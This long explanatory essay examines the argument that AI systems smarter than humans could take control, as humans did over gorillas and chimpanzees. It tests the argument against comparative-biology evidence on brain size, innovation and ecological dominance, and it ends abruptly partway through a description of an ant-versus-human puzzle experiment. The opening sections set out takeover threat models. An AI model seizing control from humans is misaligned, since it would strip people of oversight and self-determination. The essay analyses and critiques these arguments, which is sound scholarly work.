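# Cognitive capacity and ecological dominance in animals, and what they imply for AI takeover arguments

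## The argument from human dominance

Cognitive capacity is an animal's ability to learn, remember, solve problems and change its behaviour. Species differ enormously both in this capacity and in how well they do. Some spread across continents, some live on a single island, and most that have ever lived are extinct. Biologists have long asked whether cleverer animals colonise new places more easily, avoid extinction more often or beat their competitors.

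The question also matters to the debate about artificial intelligence. According to a well-known argument, humans decide what happens to gorillas and chimpanzees, and can do so because they are more intelligent, so machines more intelligent than humans might come to decide what happens to humans. A takeover argument is any argument that AI systems more intelligent than humans could take control from humanity, where control means the power to decide what happens to another species or group, including whether it survives.

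### Gorillas and chimpanzees

In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) quotes the lecture and gives the reasoning behind it in three steps: intelligence gives humans power over the world and other species; humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence; so humans face the problem of keeping power, forever, over entities far more powerful than themselves.

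Russell had already named this the "gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes machines of substantially greater intelligence. In a passage that Emmons quotes in an online discussion, Russell writes that around ten million years ago the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) put much the same question to American senators as a matter for regulation.

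In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) also uses gorillas as his example. He observes that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and he argues that human fate would likewise come to depend on a machine superintelligence. This kind of dependence does not require hostility, since a logging company can determine the future of a gorilla population without anyone in the company thinking about gorillas.

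Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, also makes this argument, comparing humans with chimpanzees. François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library, had written an essay against the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever better AI systems at accelerating speed. Chollet complained that believers in the explosion treat intelligence as a kind of superpower that lets its holders shape their surroundings almost supernaturally. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, Yudkowsky (2017) answered that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view.

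Yudkowsky also proposed a mechanism, in which a more capable agent wins by means that the other side would not identify as a winning move even after hearing them described. For example, someone in 1517 who saw the design of a modern air conditioner could not recognise it as a good way to cool a house, because the design relies on a relation between temperature and pressure that nobody then knew. Yudkowsky holds that the gap between a human and a chimpanzee is similar in kind and much larger.

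Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, returned to the theme in "Humanity's Special Power", the first chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 1*, the chapter discusses what intelligence is, whether machines can become smarter than humans, and whether there is a practical limit to how smart anything can get. If intelligence is humanity's special power and human brains are not its upper limit, something else could have more of it.

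### The argument in five steps

Written out, the shared reasoning looks like this:

1. Humans control the fate of other species.
2. They do so because they are more intelligent.
3. In general, a large advantage in intelligence brings control.
4. AI systems will have such an advantage over humans.
5. So AI systems could take control from humans.

The conclusion is about ability. Whether an AI system would want control, or would seek it without anything like wanting, is a further question. (Russell's own answer is that a highly competent machine pursuing a badly specified human objective would be enough.)

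Hardly anyone disputes premise 1 for the great apes. Premise 2 is a causal claim and is less secure. Brain size alone seems a weak explanation of the human advantage, since human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains. The reference entry *general intelligence*, which gives that figure, instead emphasizes breadth of learning. In its example, a bee is born able to build hives and a beaver has an instinct for dams, while a human can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside. In *New report*, the post announcing his paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asks how much of the performance gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from humans being individually smarter, and how much from a one-time change in the hominid line. Bostrom adds in his preface that the human advantage compounded as each generation built on the achievements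 of the one before. On that account, much of what separates humans from gorillas has accumulated across generations and is not contained in any one person's brain.

Russell points out a complication for premise 4, which is that AI abilities do not lie along one scale. A search engine remembers very well but cannot plan at all, and a chess program is the reverse, so there will be no single moment at which AI "exceeds human intelligence". He still expects that any system general enough to compare with humans would already far exceed them in many areas, because computers have large advantages in speed, memory and input. The argument requires an advantage in the abilities that bring control, but it does not specify which those are. Even a system with a huge lead in one domain can have weaknesses there. In his Senate testimony, Russell described his research group's work on Go programs rated more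 than 1,000 points above the best human player. An average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play that would not have troubled a human opponent.

The remaining premise, premise 3, extends the argument from apes to machines. It is easy to miss because the short versions of the argument omit it. Russell's three steps, for example, go directly from what intelligence has done for humans to what it would do for machines. Yudkowsky comes closest to stating the premise when he writes that "big gaps in cognitive ability correspond to big gaps in pragmatic capability", although he presents his reply as a test of Chollet's arguments and does not attempt a full case for an intelligence explosion there.

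Some definitions of intelligence and power make premise 3 true but useless. Russell, following a long tradition in AI, counts a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. He defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. It follows almost from the definitions alone that much more intelligence means more power. But then nobody can establish that AI will be more intelligent than humans, in the relevant sense, without first establishing that it would get its way against them, which is what the argument was supposed to show. Premise 3 is informative only if intelligence and success can be measured separately. In animals they more or less can, since a biologist can estimate how well a bird solves problems and then check separately whether its species thrives.

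### A sample of one

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a 2023 post on the online forum LessWrong labelled "underinformed musings", questions whether smarter animals generally dominate less smart ones. It grants that the comparison between humans and chimpanzees is compelling, but objects that one case is not enough. Chimpanzees live alongside lions and leopards, but they do not dominate them or radically reshape the landscape for their own purposes, and the big cats kill chimpanzees fairly often. The author knows of no general pattern in which smarter animals are safe from less smart ones, wipe out those that threaten them, or control the local ecosystem.

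The post suggests that human dominance has some explanation other than a general rule that smarter animals win. Perhaps humans crossed a qualitative divide that other animals did not (the threshold view). A similar divide might lie between humans and future AI. The author considers this an open question and has seen no reason to be, say, 90% confident that such a divide exists.

The objection is stronger than it first looks. The literature cites gorillas, chimpanzees and octopuses as animals that humans outclass, but these are not three independent pieces of evidence, because humans are the dominant species in every comparison. Each comparison also involves whatever else is peculiar about humans, such as their hands, language and large cooperative groups.

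The leopard example, however, is weaker evidence than the post suggests. Leopards sometimes kill people too, but they don't control the human future, so a species can lose individuals to a predator and still dominate it. The post also offers no data, only its author's impression that the pattern is missing, and the author invites correction.

Proponents can reasonably reply that one case can support a general rule when it is clear why the case came out as it did. The first nuclear test was excellent evidence about the second bomb because the physicists understood why the first had gone off. Yudkowsky's account of unrecognisable strategies is meant to supply that kind of understanding. But in his air conditioner example, the people of 1517 had the same brains as the people of 2017 and lacked five centuries of accumulated knowledge. The example therefore shows what knowledge can do and leaves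 open how much a better brain would add.

Magnus Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) gives another reason to doubt that AI would stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees. Humans can already use conceptual tools such as game theory and evolutionary theory to say something about any possible future intelligence, for example that its resources will be finite and that patterns within it will compete for them. Chimpanzees can hardly understand human politics or science to a similar extent. If Vinding is right, even a large gap between humans and machines need not be like the gap between chimpanzees and humans. This weakens the analogy but doesn't settle who would win, because humans might understand a machine in outline and still be unable to stop it.

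Chollet instead compared humans with one another. He argued that if intelligence brought power in proportion, people with exceptionally high IQs would take over the world, and they do not. Yudkowsky replies that humans are all "the same make and model of car", with the same engine and only slight differences in size and ornament. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than anyone else's or ten thousand times faster, so the careers of geniuses are little evidence of what a much larger gap in intelligence would do.

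This seems right as far as it goes. A defender of premise 3 could likewise say that the gap between animals such as a crow and a pigeon may be too small to matter. But each comparison set aside for this reason is one fewer piece of evidence for the general rule, and if the defender sets them all aside, humans are the only evidence left.

Yudkowsky has one other source of evidence, the fossil record of human ancestors. He argues from the growth of hominid brains over the last few million years, together with basic population genetics, that the returns on additional brain size were rising over that period. This evidence covers many generations but only one lineage, and it concerns returns in surviving offspring rather than in control over other species.

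### How species become data

The obvious way to get beyond a sample of one is to include other animal species. Researchers can measure each species' cognitive capacity and success, then check whether species with more of one tend to have more of the other. They usually summarize the result with a correlation coefficient, which ranges from −1 (a perfect linear relation in which one measure falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect linear relation in which both rise together).

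An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose people have released three species of crow and three species of quail on many islands. A researcher measures each species' success by how often it established a self-sustaining population, and its cognitive capacity only by the weight of its brain.

Raw brain weight will not do, since big animals have big brains for reasons that have little to do with cleverness. So the researcher first fits a curve for the brain that a bird of a given size usually has. Say the curve is

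expected brain mass = 0.1 × (body mass)^(2/3), with both in grams.

A bird of 1,000 grams should then have a brain of 10 grams, and a bird of 125 grams a brain of 2.5 grams. If their brains actually weigh 8 grams and 3 grams, the large bird's brain is 20% lighter than expected and the small bird's is 20% heavier than expected. This difference from the expected mass is called relative brain size. Researchers generally calculate it using logarithms, as a species' distance above or below the fitted line, but the ratio of actual to expected mass conveys the same idea. The relative brain sizes of the six species are as follows.

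| Species | Actual brain ÷ expected brain | Introductions that led to establishment |
|---|---|---|
| Crow A | 1.2 | 70% |
| Crow B | 1.3 | 60% |
| Crow C | 1.4 | 70% |
| Quail A | 0.7 | 30% |
| Quail B | 0.8 | 20% |
| Quail C | 0.9 | 30% |

Across all six species, the correlation between brain size and success is about 0.93, but within the crows and within the quails it is zero. The smallest-brained and largest-brained crows did equally well. The overall correlation therefore comes from a single difference between the two families, which may go back to one split between their ancestors. The three crow species resemble one another in brain and in much else because they are related, so their successes are not three independent pieces of evidence.

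Phylogenetic correction is the statistical adjustment for this problem. One method works down the family tree and, at each fork, compares the two branches: did the branch with the larger relative brain also do better? Six species yield five such comparisons, four of them inside the families and one between crows and quails. Here the four inside the families show no consistent trend, and everything rests on the fifth. Another method keeps all the species in one regression,

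success = a + b × (relative brain size) + error,

but drops the usual assumption that the errors are independent. It lets the errors of two species be more alike the more ancestry the species share, so that a cluster of cousins counts for less than the same number of distant relatives. Either way, a convincing result needs many separate forks at which the brainier branch came out ahead.

Even that would not show that brains were the cause. Suppose that people released crows 200 at a time and quails 20 at a time. A large founding group is less likely to die out through bad luck, so group size might explain the crows' record. This is called confounding, in which a third factor related to both measurements produces or hides a correlation between them. The researcher can add the number released to the regression, but that would not help with these six species, because every large-brained species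 was also released in large groups. To separate the two explanations, the researcher would need data on large-brained species released in small groups and small-brained species released in large ones.

Testing whether larger brains help species survive also requires knowing which other factors to measure. Diet, lifespan, breeding rate and the variety of habitats a species can use may all vary with brain size, and any of them may affect survival directly. Causation can also run the other way, if living in varied habitats favours the evolution of a larger brain. Researchers cannot randomly assign brain sizes to wild species, so comparative studies have to address these rival explanations one at a time, and any factor they did not record can still bias the result.

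## How cognitive capacity is measured across species

The researcher in the crow and quail example measured cleverness only by brain weight, but real comparative studies can choose from several measures. No single intelligence test works for both crocodiles and songbirds, so researchers use proxies, which are quantities they can measure in many species and expect to rise and fall with cognitive capacity. The common ones are absolute brain size, relative brain size, the number of neurons in the brain, innovation rate, and performance on laboratory tasks. These five proxies don't all rank species in the same order, so the meaning of a claim that smarter animals do better depends on which measure of "smarter" it uses.

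### Brains and neurons

Absolute brain size is the mass or volume of the whole brain. The argument for using it is that harder problems take more neural tissue. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* cites research in which self-control and a combined score of general cognitive ability both rose strongly with absolute brain size. But differences in body size confound comparisons between species. Elephants and whales have much larger brains than humans, and according to *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, they use more of that tissue to run their bodies.

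Relative brain size corrects for this, as in the crow and quail example. In logarithms, the line for the expected brain is

log(brain mass) = a + b × log(body mass),

and a species' residual is its distance above or below that line. The crow and quail curve was invented. Fristoe and Botero (2019), in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, fitted a real one to 2,062 bird species, with a = −1.08 and b = 0.594. (The figures below take logarithms to base 10 and masses in grams.) Because b is less than 1, brains grow more slowly than bodies. A bird ten times as heavy as another has an expected brain only about 3.9 times as heavy.

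The logarithm of 1,000 is 3, so a 1,000-gram bird has an expected log brain mass of −1.08 + 0.594 × 3 = 0.702, which corresponds to a brain of 5.0 grams. If bird A and bird B both weigh 1,000 grams but have brains of 10 and 4 grams, their log brain masses are 1.000 and 0.602. Subtracting 0.702 from each gives residuals of 0.298 for bird A and −0.100 for bird B.

| Bird | Body mass | Expected brain | Actual brain | Residual | Actual ÷ expected |
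|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (imaginary) | 1,000 g | 5.0 g | 10 g | +0.30 | 2.0 |
| B (imaginary) | 1,000 g | 5.0 g | 4 g | −0.10 | 0.8 |
| Ostrich | 120,050 g | 87 g | 40.25 g | −0.33 | 0.47 |

The correction for body weight can change how two birds rank only if their weights differ. Clark, Burdass and colleagues (2025) note in *Palaeognath birds innovate to solve a novel foraging problem* that the ostrich has the largest brain of any living bird, but on Fristoe and Botero's line that brain is less than half the size expected for a bird of that weight.

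The zero point depends on how the researcher fits the line. Fristoe and Botero's main line allows for shared ancestry. They also fitted an ordinary regression, which predicts a 6.9-gram brain for a 1,000-gram bird. A bird of that weight with a 6-gram brain is therefore large-brained by the main line but small-brained by the ordinary regression. The choice of line hardly changes the ranking of species, since the two sets of residuals correlate at 0.99.

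You can't tell from either kind of brain size how many neurons a brain contains. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues, 2022) combines new neuron counts for 144 species of reptiles and birds with published counts, for a total of 251 species, including mammals. A 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has 83 million neurons, about half as many as a goldcrest, a 4.5-gram songbird. On average, birds and mammals have brains six to eight times as large as those of reptiles of the same body weight, but about twenty times as many neurons.

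Kverková and colleagues also found that birds with relatively large brains tend to pack their neurons more densely than expected, so their relative brain size indirectly tracks the number of neurons. Mammals as a whole show no such pattern, although primates do. Relative brain size is therefore probably a better proxy in birds than in mammals, which helps because much of the evidence on colonisation and extinction comes from birds. Even a neuron count is an incomplete measure, because processing capacity also depends on how neurons connect and how fast signals travel between them. Biologists have measured these properties in too few species to make comparisons.

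### Counting inventions in the wild

In 1921 people in Swaythling, near Southampton, saw blue tits opening milk bottles on doorsteps and drinking the cream. By 1949 observers had noted the habit in hundreds of places across England, Wales and Ireland. Lefebvre (2013), in *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, recalls that biologists argued for decades about whether the birds were copying one another, but hardly anyone asked why tits, rather than other birds, had invented the trick. Lefebvre and colleagues began to count such inventions species by species. According to Lea, Chow and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral flexibility*, the first count covered 17 orders of birds in North America and the British Isles, and the orders with more reported innovations had larger forebrains for their body size.

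The database has since grown to cover most regions of the world. Its compilers searched 204 ornithology journals published between 1960 and 2018 and collected more than 3,800 reports of birds feeding in new ways (Wang and Liu, 2021, *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions*). They included a report if its author used words such as "novel", "unusual" or "not noted before". They classed new foods as consumer innovations and new techniques as technical innovations. Examples are a Himalayan griffon, normally a carrion eater, feeding on pine needles (consumer) and a white-winged chough opening mussels with a tool (technical).

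Of the 8,645 bird species in the data that Wang and Liu used, 7,397 had no recorded innovation. Many of these birds may live where few ornithologists go. To allow for this, researchers usually fit a line that predicts the logarithm of a species' innovation count from the logarithm of the number of papers about it. The innovation rate is how far the species falls above or below that line. Relative brain size is calculated in the same way, from brain size and body weight. A bird with ten innovations and two thousand papers can then score below one with four innovations and fifty papers.

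Lefebvre reports that macaques rank near the top of the primates on raw counts but drop out of the leading group once the counts are corrected for research effort, whereas chimpanzees stay about four standard deviations above the primate average. Crows and ravens are more than eight standard deviations above the bird average. Lefebvre lists thirteen possible biases of this kind and argues that including the main ones in the analysis deals with them. Even so, counts for the same species in different regions agree only moderately, with a coefficient of 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

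One of those biases complicates the question of whether intelligence brings success. Observers have more chances to see unusual behavior in species that are abundant or live in towns, so a species that is already thriving is more likely to enter the database as an innovator. Controlling for the number of papers removes some of this effect but perhaps not all of it. Brain size has many faults as a proxy, but it avoids this bias because it doesn't depend on how often people observe a species.

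### Puzzles, colours and transparent tubes

Captive tests let researchers set every animal the same problem. In a puzzle box, food lies behind a lid or some other obstacle. In reversal learning, the animal learns that one colour marks the food, then the experimenter swaps the colours. In a detour task, which measures self-control, food sits in a transparent tube, and the animal must resist pecking at the wall and go round to the open end. Biologists have described all three as tests of "behavioural flexibility". Lea and colleagues found that researchers used the term for anything from learning in general to a talent for new foraging methods, and judged that this range of uses had caused confusion.

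Audet, Couture and colleagues (2024), in *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild*, tested whether these tasks measure the same thing. They studied 203 birds from 15 species of passerines, the order that includes songbirds and about half of all bird species. They caught 178 of them around a field station in New York State, and the other 25 were domesticated zebra finches and canaries. Over six days, they gave each bird four food puzzles (a lid to pull, a lid to flip, foil to pierce and a stick to drag), a detour task, a colour-learning task and its reversal. A bird's puzzle score was the average number of trials it needed to solve each puzzle, with a puzzle it failed ten times counted as 11.

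Species that were good at one puzzle tended to be good at the others. The better puzzle-solvers also had more recorded technical innovations in the wild, and larger brains in both absolute and relative terms. They did not have significantly more food innovations, though such innovations may reflect a broad diet more than ingenuity. Differences in shyness, fear of new objects and diet breadth did not explain these results.

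Reversal learning and self-control showed no detectable link with innovation, brain size or puzzle-solving. Audet and colleagues suggest that persistence is one reason. A persistent bird will eventually get a lid off a puzzle, but it will fail at reversal learning if it keeps choosing the old colour. If they are right, puzzle-solving and reversal learning call for opposite habits, though biologists have taken both as signs of flexibility.

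The positive findings here are firmer than the negative ones. With 15 species, the study could detect only a fairly strong relationship. The estimated effect of absolute brain size on reversal learning was in the same direction as its effect on puzzle-solving and about half as large, but its margin of error included both zero and the full puzzle-solving effect. Earlier studies also found relationships that this one did not. Lefebvre cites correlations between innovation rate and reversal learning across seven bird families and across six primate species. In 23 primate species, self-control also correlated with brain size and innovation rate. Primates and songbirds may differ, or the samples may be too small to tell.

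### How far brain size and innovation agree

Lefebvre makes the strongest case that the proxies measure something in common. In primates, innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and the extraction of hidden food all vary together across species, which may reflect one general ability. Birds with higher innovation rates also have relatively larger brains. But relative brain size accounts for only 13.4% of the variation in technical innovation among bird families, and the figure in primates is 13–18%. These percentages correspond to correlations of roughly 0.4, so relative brain size alone is a weak predictor of how inventive a species is.

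Wang and Liu studied birds that people had introduced to new countries. Among the 144 species for which they could compare innovation with brain size, the correlation was close to zero, at −0.046 for all innovations and −0.005 for technical ones. With a sample of that size, the true value for all innovations could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.2 and +0.1, which excludes the 0.4 that Lefebvre's figures imply.

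There are reasons not to treat this as a refutation. Wang and Liu describe using total counts of innovations, with no adjustment for research effort. Their plain correlation ignores shared ancestry, and the birds people chose to transport are not a random sample. They also do not say whether they corrected brain size for body size, which matters because Lefebvre had found that innovation and uncorrected brain size do not correlate in birds. Large-bodied groups such as ostriches and turkeys have big brains and few innovations. However, a later survey, which *Recent developments in parrot cognition* summarises, did find a link with absolute brain size, and with the number of neurons in the part of the forebrain most associated with complex cognition. Anyone who treats brain size and innovation rate as interchangeable still has to explain why they did not correlate in this sample, especially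 since Wang and Liu found that innovation did help to predict which introductions succeeded.

### Emus, rheas and a loose bolt

Emus, rheas and ostriches are hard cases for both proxies. They belong to the palaeognaths, a small and ancient branch of birds with the smallest brains relative to body size. A survey of 111 bird species listed one new food for each of the three and no new techniques. Clark and colleagues could not tell whether the birds were unable to invent techniques or nobody had looked for them, so they tested nine birds at an English zoo.

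The apparatus was a clear disc with five food chambers behind a wheel with a single hole. A bird could reach a piece of lettuce by turning the wheel until the hole lined up with a chamber. All three emus and one of the two rheas did this, 52 times in total, and in about 90% of cases they moved the hole towards a chamber that contained food. Within five minutes of its first session, the same rhea had already twisted out the bolt that held the wheel on, which exposed all five chambers at once. The other rhea never approached the apparatus, and none of the four ostriches moved the wheel.

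Clark and colleagues describe the solutions as simple products of exploration and trial and error. No other species has tried the same task, so there is no benchmark for the emus' performance. The ostriches may have failed because of their small brains, but they were also wary, showed little interest in the lettuce, and may have been poorly suited to the disc. The experiment included only nine birds, too few to test whether brain size predicts problem-solving.

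It does show that a gap in the innovation database can result from a lack of observers. It also counts against Lefebvre's suggestion that innovation might require an enlarged brain, at least when the innovation is this simple. Clark and colleagues add that if a crow or a parrot had removed the bolt so quickly, they would probably have felt free to credit it with insight. The innovation database consists of people's descriptions of what animals do, and expectations about which animals are clever can affect those descriptions.

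### Objections to brain size, and replies

In *A critique of comparative studies of brain size* (2007), Healy and Rowe objected to the assumptions behind this research, including what brain size is supposed to mean, and to how researchers collect and combine data. They called for experiments to back up the correlations. In *Adding the neuro to cognition* (2022), Healy argues that whole-brain size is at best a very crude measure of cognition, because different parts of a brain do different jobs, such as controlling hormones or movement.

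Healy's main example is birds that hide food and find it again, in some species months later. These birds have a larger hippocampus, a region involved in spatial memory, than birds that do not store food. Black-capped chickadees from Alaska store more food than those from Colorado, recover a greater share of it, and have a larger hippocampus. Yet food-storing birds did not consistently do better than other birds in memory tests. When a clear difference was found in tits, the storers remembered a location for longer but showed no sign of being able to remember more locations. Selection had enlarged one region for one purpose, and a measure of the whole brain could easily miss that change.

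Defenders of brain size reply that brain regions do not usually change so independently. According to Fristoe and Botero, the parts of a bird's brain tend to grow or shrink together across species, and differences in relative brain size mostly come from regions involved in executive function, the control of attention and action. Lefebvre adds that innovation correlates about equally strongly with the size of the whole brain, the forebrain or the forebrain's association areas. This is a reasonable defence of using brain size to compare hundreds of bird species, but it does not help with close relatives such as the chickadees.

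Published measurements can also be unreliable. *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size* (Hooper, Brett and Thornton, 2022) compared published figures for more than 1,000 bird species. For one parakeet, 159 other species fell between the highest and lowest estimates. One dataset gave a fairywren's body mass as 0.98 grams where others gave 9.8, apparently because of a typing error. On Fristoe and Botero's line, that error alone would make the bird's relative brain size look almost four times too large.

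Hooper and colleagues then modelled brain size in 59 species of crows and their relatives. Whether they found that variable environments go with larger brains depended on which source of climate data they used. The effect of climate also lost statistical significance when they reclassified species in which only some populations migrate. In *Why big brains?*, Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021) point out that when relative brain size is calculated as residuals, using those residuals as data in a further regression can bias the result. They also cite evidence that brain size in carnivores has lagged behind body size over evolutionary time, so a species can look small-brained only because its body grew recently.

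In *Four errors and a fallacy*, Dunbar and Shultz blame most of the disputes on conceptual mistakes in how researchers frame and test hypotheses, and think that treating the animal as a whole biological system would resolve them. Hooper and colleagues concede that their estimates varied much less than their conclusions, because small changes pushed results across the threshold for statistical significance. They also modelled why large brains evolve, which is a separate question from whether large-brained species do well. Random errors in measuring brain size usually weaken a correlation, so they are more likely to hide a real advantage than to produce a false one. Flexible modelling choices are more worrying because they can do either.

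### What the proxies leave out

Nearly all the behavioural evidence concerns getting food, but skill in one area need not carry over to another. *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* reports that among North American members of the crow family, heavy food-storers such as Clark's nutcracker do best on spatial tasks, while the highly social pinyon jay does better on tasks that mimic social problems. A single score would not show this difference. There are also few records of birds learning from others. When Lefebvre reviewed the field, there were fewer than 100 field reports of birds learning to feed by copying, compared with more than 2,300 innovations.

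None of the behavioural proxies measures planning. A bird can flip a lid or turn a wheel by trying things until something works, and a detour task takes only seconds. Brain size may track the ability to plan, but biologists have no planning scores for hundreds of species to check this against. Language is even harder to include. Many songbirds learn their songs, and researchers can compare the complexity of that learning across species, but a bird cannot use a song to tell another bird what to do tomorrow. Only humans have language in that sense, so comparisons among other species cannot measure what language adds.

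## What counts as ecological dominance

A researcher testing whether cleverer species do better also has to define "better". Calling a species "dominant" can mean that it founds populations in new places (establishment), avoids extinction (persistence), wins contests with other species (competitive dominance), makes up a large share of living matter, or determines what happens to other species (control). A species can meet any one of these criteria without meeting the others.

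| Meaning | Measure | A species that has it | What the same species lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establishment | Share of introductions that lead to a self-sustaining population | Argentine ants have settled on several continents | They lose one-on-one fights with Australian meat ants |
| Persistence | Red List category or, for fossils, how long the lineage lasted | The tuatara is the last of an order of reptiles more than 200 million years old | It lives wild only in New Zealand |
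| Competitive dominance | Share of contests won | Tigers drive off leopards and sometimes kill them | Tigers are in a worse Red List category than leopards |
| Share of living mass | Tonnes of carbon | Cattle outweigh all wild mammals several times over | People decide how many cattle live |
| Control | How far one species can change another's numbers on purpose | Humans can decide whether gorillas survive | Humans make up about 0.01% of living mass |

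Biologists use "success" and "dominance" in different ways. Wilson (1990), in *Success and Dominance in Ecosystems*, defines success as how long a species and its descendants last, and dominance as how abundant they are and how much of the available biomass and energy they take. Neither definition includes power over other species.

Control is the hardest of the five to measure, because a change in a species' numbers does not show that anyone chose it. *Evolutionary Footprint* (2026) proposes a score for how far a pressure such as human activity has changed the abundance and diversity of other species since a reference date, which is 1500 for mammals. This score measures influence, so it would also be high for a fungus that infects amphibian skin and has helped to wipe out dozens of frog species, even though the fungus cannot choose whether frogs survive. Evidence of control has to come from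 cases in which one side tried to bring about an outcome and either succeeded or failed.

### Dominance by weight

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) combines hundreds of studies into a census of all living matter. It measures biomass by carbon content, so that differences in water content don't distort comparisons between organisms, and estimates the total at about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. The shares and ratios below follow from the paper's rounded figures.

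| Group | Carbon (billion tonnes) | Share of all life | Mass relative to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | 82% | 7,500 |
| Bacteria | 70 | 13% | 1,200 |
| All animals | 2 | 0.4% | 33 |
| Arthropods (insects, spiders, crustaceans and their relatives) | 1.2 | 0.2% | 20 |
| Fish | 0.7 | 0.1% | 12 |
| Livestock | 0.1 | 0.02% | 1.7 |
| Humans | 0.06 | 0.01% | 1 |
| Antarctic krill (one species) | 0.05 | 0.01% | 0.8 |
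| Wild mammals | 0.007 | 0.001% | 0.1 |
| Poultry | 0.005 | 0.001% | 0.08 |

By this measure, organisms without brains account for more than 99% of life. The estimate for bacteria could be wrong by a factor of ten, but Bar-On and colleagues put the probability that plants are the heaviest kingdom at about 90%. Plants still come first if we exclude wood, which is fairly inert, and the slow-living bacteria deep underground. The estimate for arthropods is also rough. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, used far more data and estimated that land arthropods contain about 0.15 billion tonnes of carbon, close to the total for people and livestock together.

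Humans rank near the top in biomass among single species, along with cattle and Antarctic krill. This is a slightly fairer comparison than one between humans and groups that contain up to a million species. But krill have no power over people, and cattle don't even control their own numbers. Livestock outweigh humans, and poultry outweigh wild birds about three to one, because people breed them. Most of that mass would disappear if people stopped.

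The ranking also depends on what one measures. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (2025) multiplies mass by distance travelled. By this measure, people account for roughly 4,000 billion tonne-kilometres a year and all bacteria for much less than 50 billion, although bacteria have a far greater total mass.

### Ants

Ants suggest that animals can be ecologically dominant without being individually clever. The average soil ant, including its brain, has a dry weight of 0.84 milligrams. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that about 50,000 trillion ants live in soil and leaf litter, or six million for every person. Those ants contain about a fifth as much carbon as humanity does, though the true figure could be under a tenth or as much as two-fifths. Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, note that ant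 numbers are still uncertain. Social insect colonies have been dominant in most land habitats for at least 50 million years, according to Harvard Magazine's *Stinging the Dinosaurs* (2008).

Wilson and his co-author Bert Hölldobler attributed the rise of ants to their "highly developed, self-sacrificial colonial existence", in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Unexpected Economist E. O. Wilson* (2024). Self-sacrifice matters most in war. Moffett (2019) says in *Ants, Humans, and the Lessons of War* that only humans and social insects have populations large enough to wage full-scale war. Worker ants are sterile, so a worker that dies fighting for its colony gives up no offspring of its own.

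Argentine ants show how much a species can gain from numbers. Ships accidentally carried them around the world in the nineteenth century, and *From Ant Wars to Human Wars* (Slee, 2023) describes the "supercolonies" they then formed, with thousands of nests and up to a trillion workers. According to *Ant warfare*, an article from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, the much larger meat ant wins every duel with an Argentine ant, but Argentine ants fight in far greater numbers.

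Lanchester's laws, a pair of formulas from the First World War, show when numbers can make up for weakness. If fighters can only meet one at a time, then

strength of an army = (fighting ability of each member) × (number of members).

If they can all attack at once, several can gang up on one, and numbers count for more:

strength of an army = (fighting ability of each member) × (number of members)².

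If one meat ant has four times the fighting ability of an Argentine ant, 50 meat ants are a match for 200 Argentine ants in a narrow tunnel. On open ground they match only 100, because 4 × 50² = 1 × 100². Lymbery and colleagues (2023), in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, tested this idea with simulated armies in a video game and then with real ants. Small armies of large ants did better against large armies of small ants when the terrain was complex. A change of terrain can therefore reverse which of two species wins, without any change in how clever either one is.

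### Whether a colony can be clever

For social insects, the relevant cognitive capacity may be the colony's rather than the individual's. Feinerman and Korman (2017), in *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects*, distinguish groups that amplify what one member knows from groups that do something no member could do alone.

Ants forage mostly by amplifying each other's discoveries. An ant that finds food lays a scent trail on its way home, and others follow it. In many species, the followers add scent only on the way back, and only if they found the food worthwhile. The scent evaporates, so a trail to an exhausted source fades. Colonies choose nests by a process closer to voting. Scouts assess a possible nest on features such as its volume, entrance and darkness, and the colony moves once enough scouts favour one site. This process can correct individual errors. A lone ant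 that prefers site A to site B may change its preference after seeing a third site that is worse than both. Whole colonies tend to avoid this mistake because they often decide before any one scout has visited several sites.

In other cases, no individual works out the solution. When a team of ants carrying a large piece of food runs into an obstacle, the load begins to slide sideways towards the obstacle's edge, even if no ant has detected the obstacle or changed its behaviour.

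In an experiment at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) had ants and people move a T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits, in mazes built to fit each species (*Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*). The ants worked alone or in groups of about seven or about 80, and the people worked alone or in groups of six to nine or 26 (Weizmann Institute, *Ants vs. Humans*, 2024). The researchers told some of the human groups not to speak or gesture, and had them wear masks and sunglasses.

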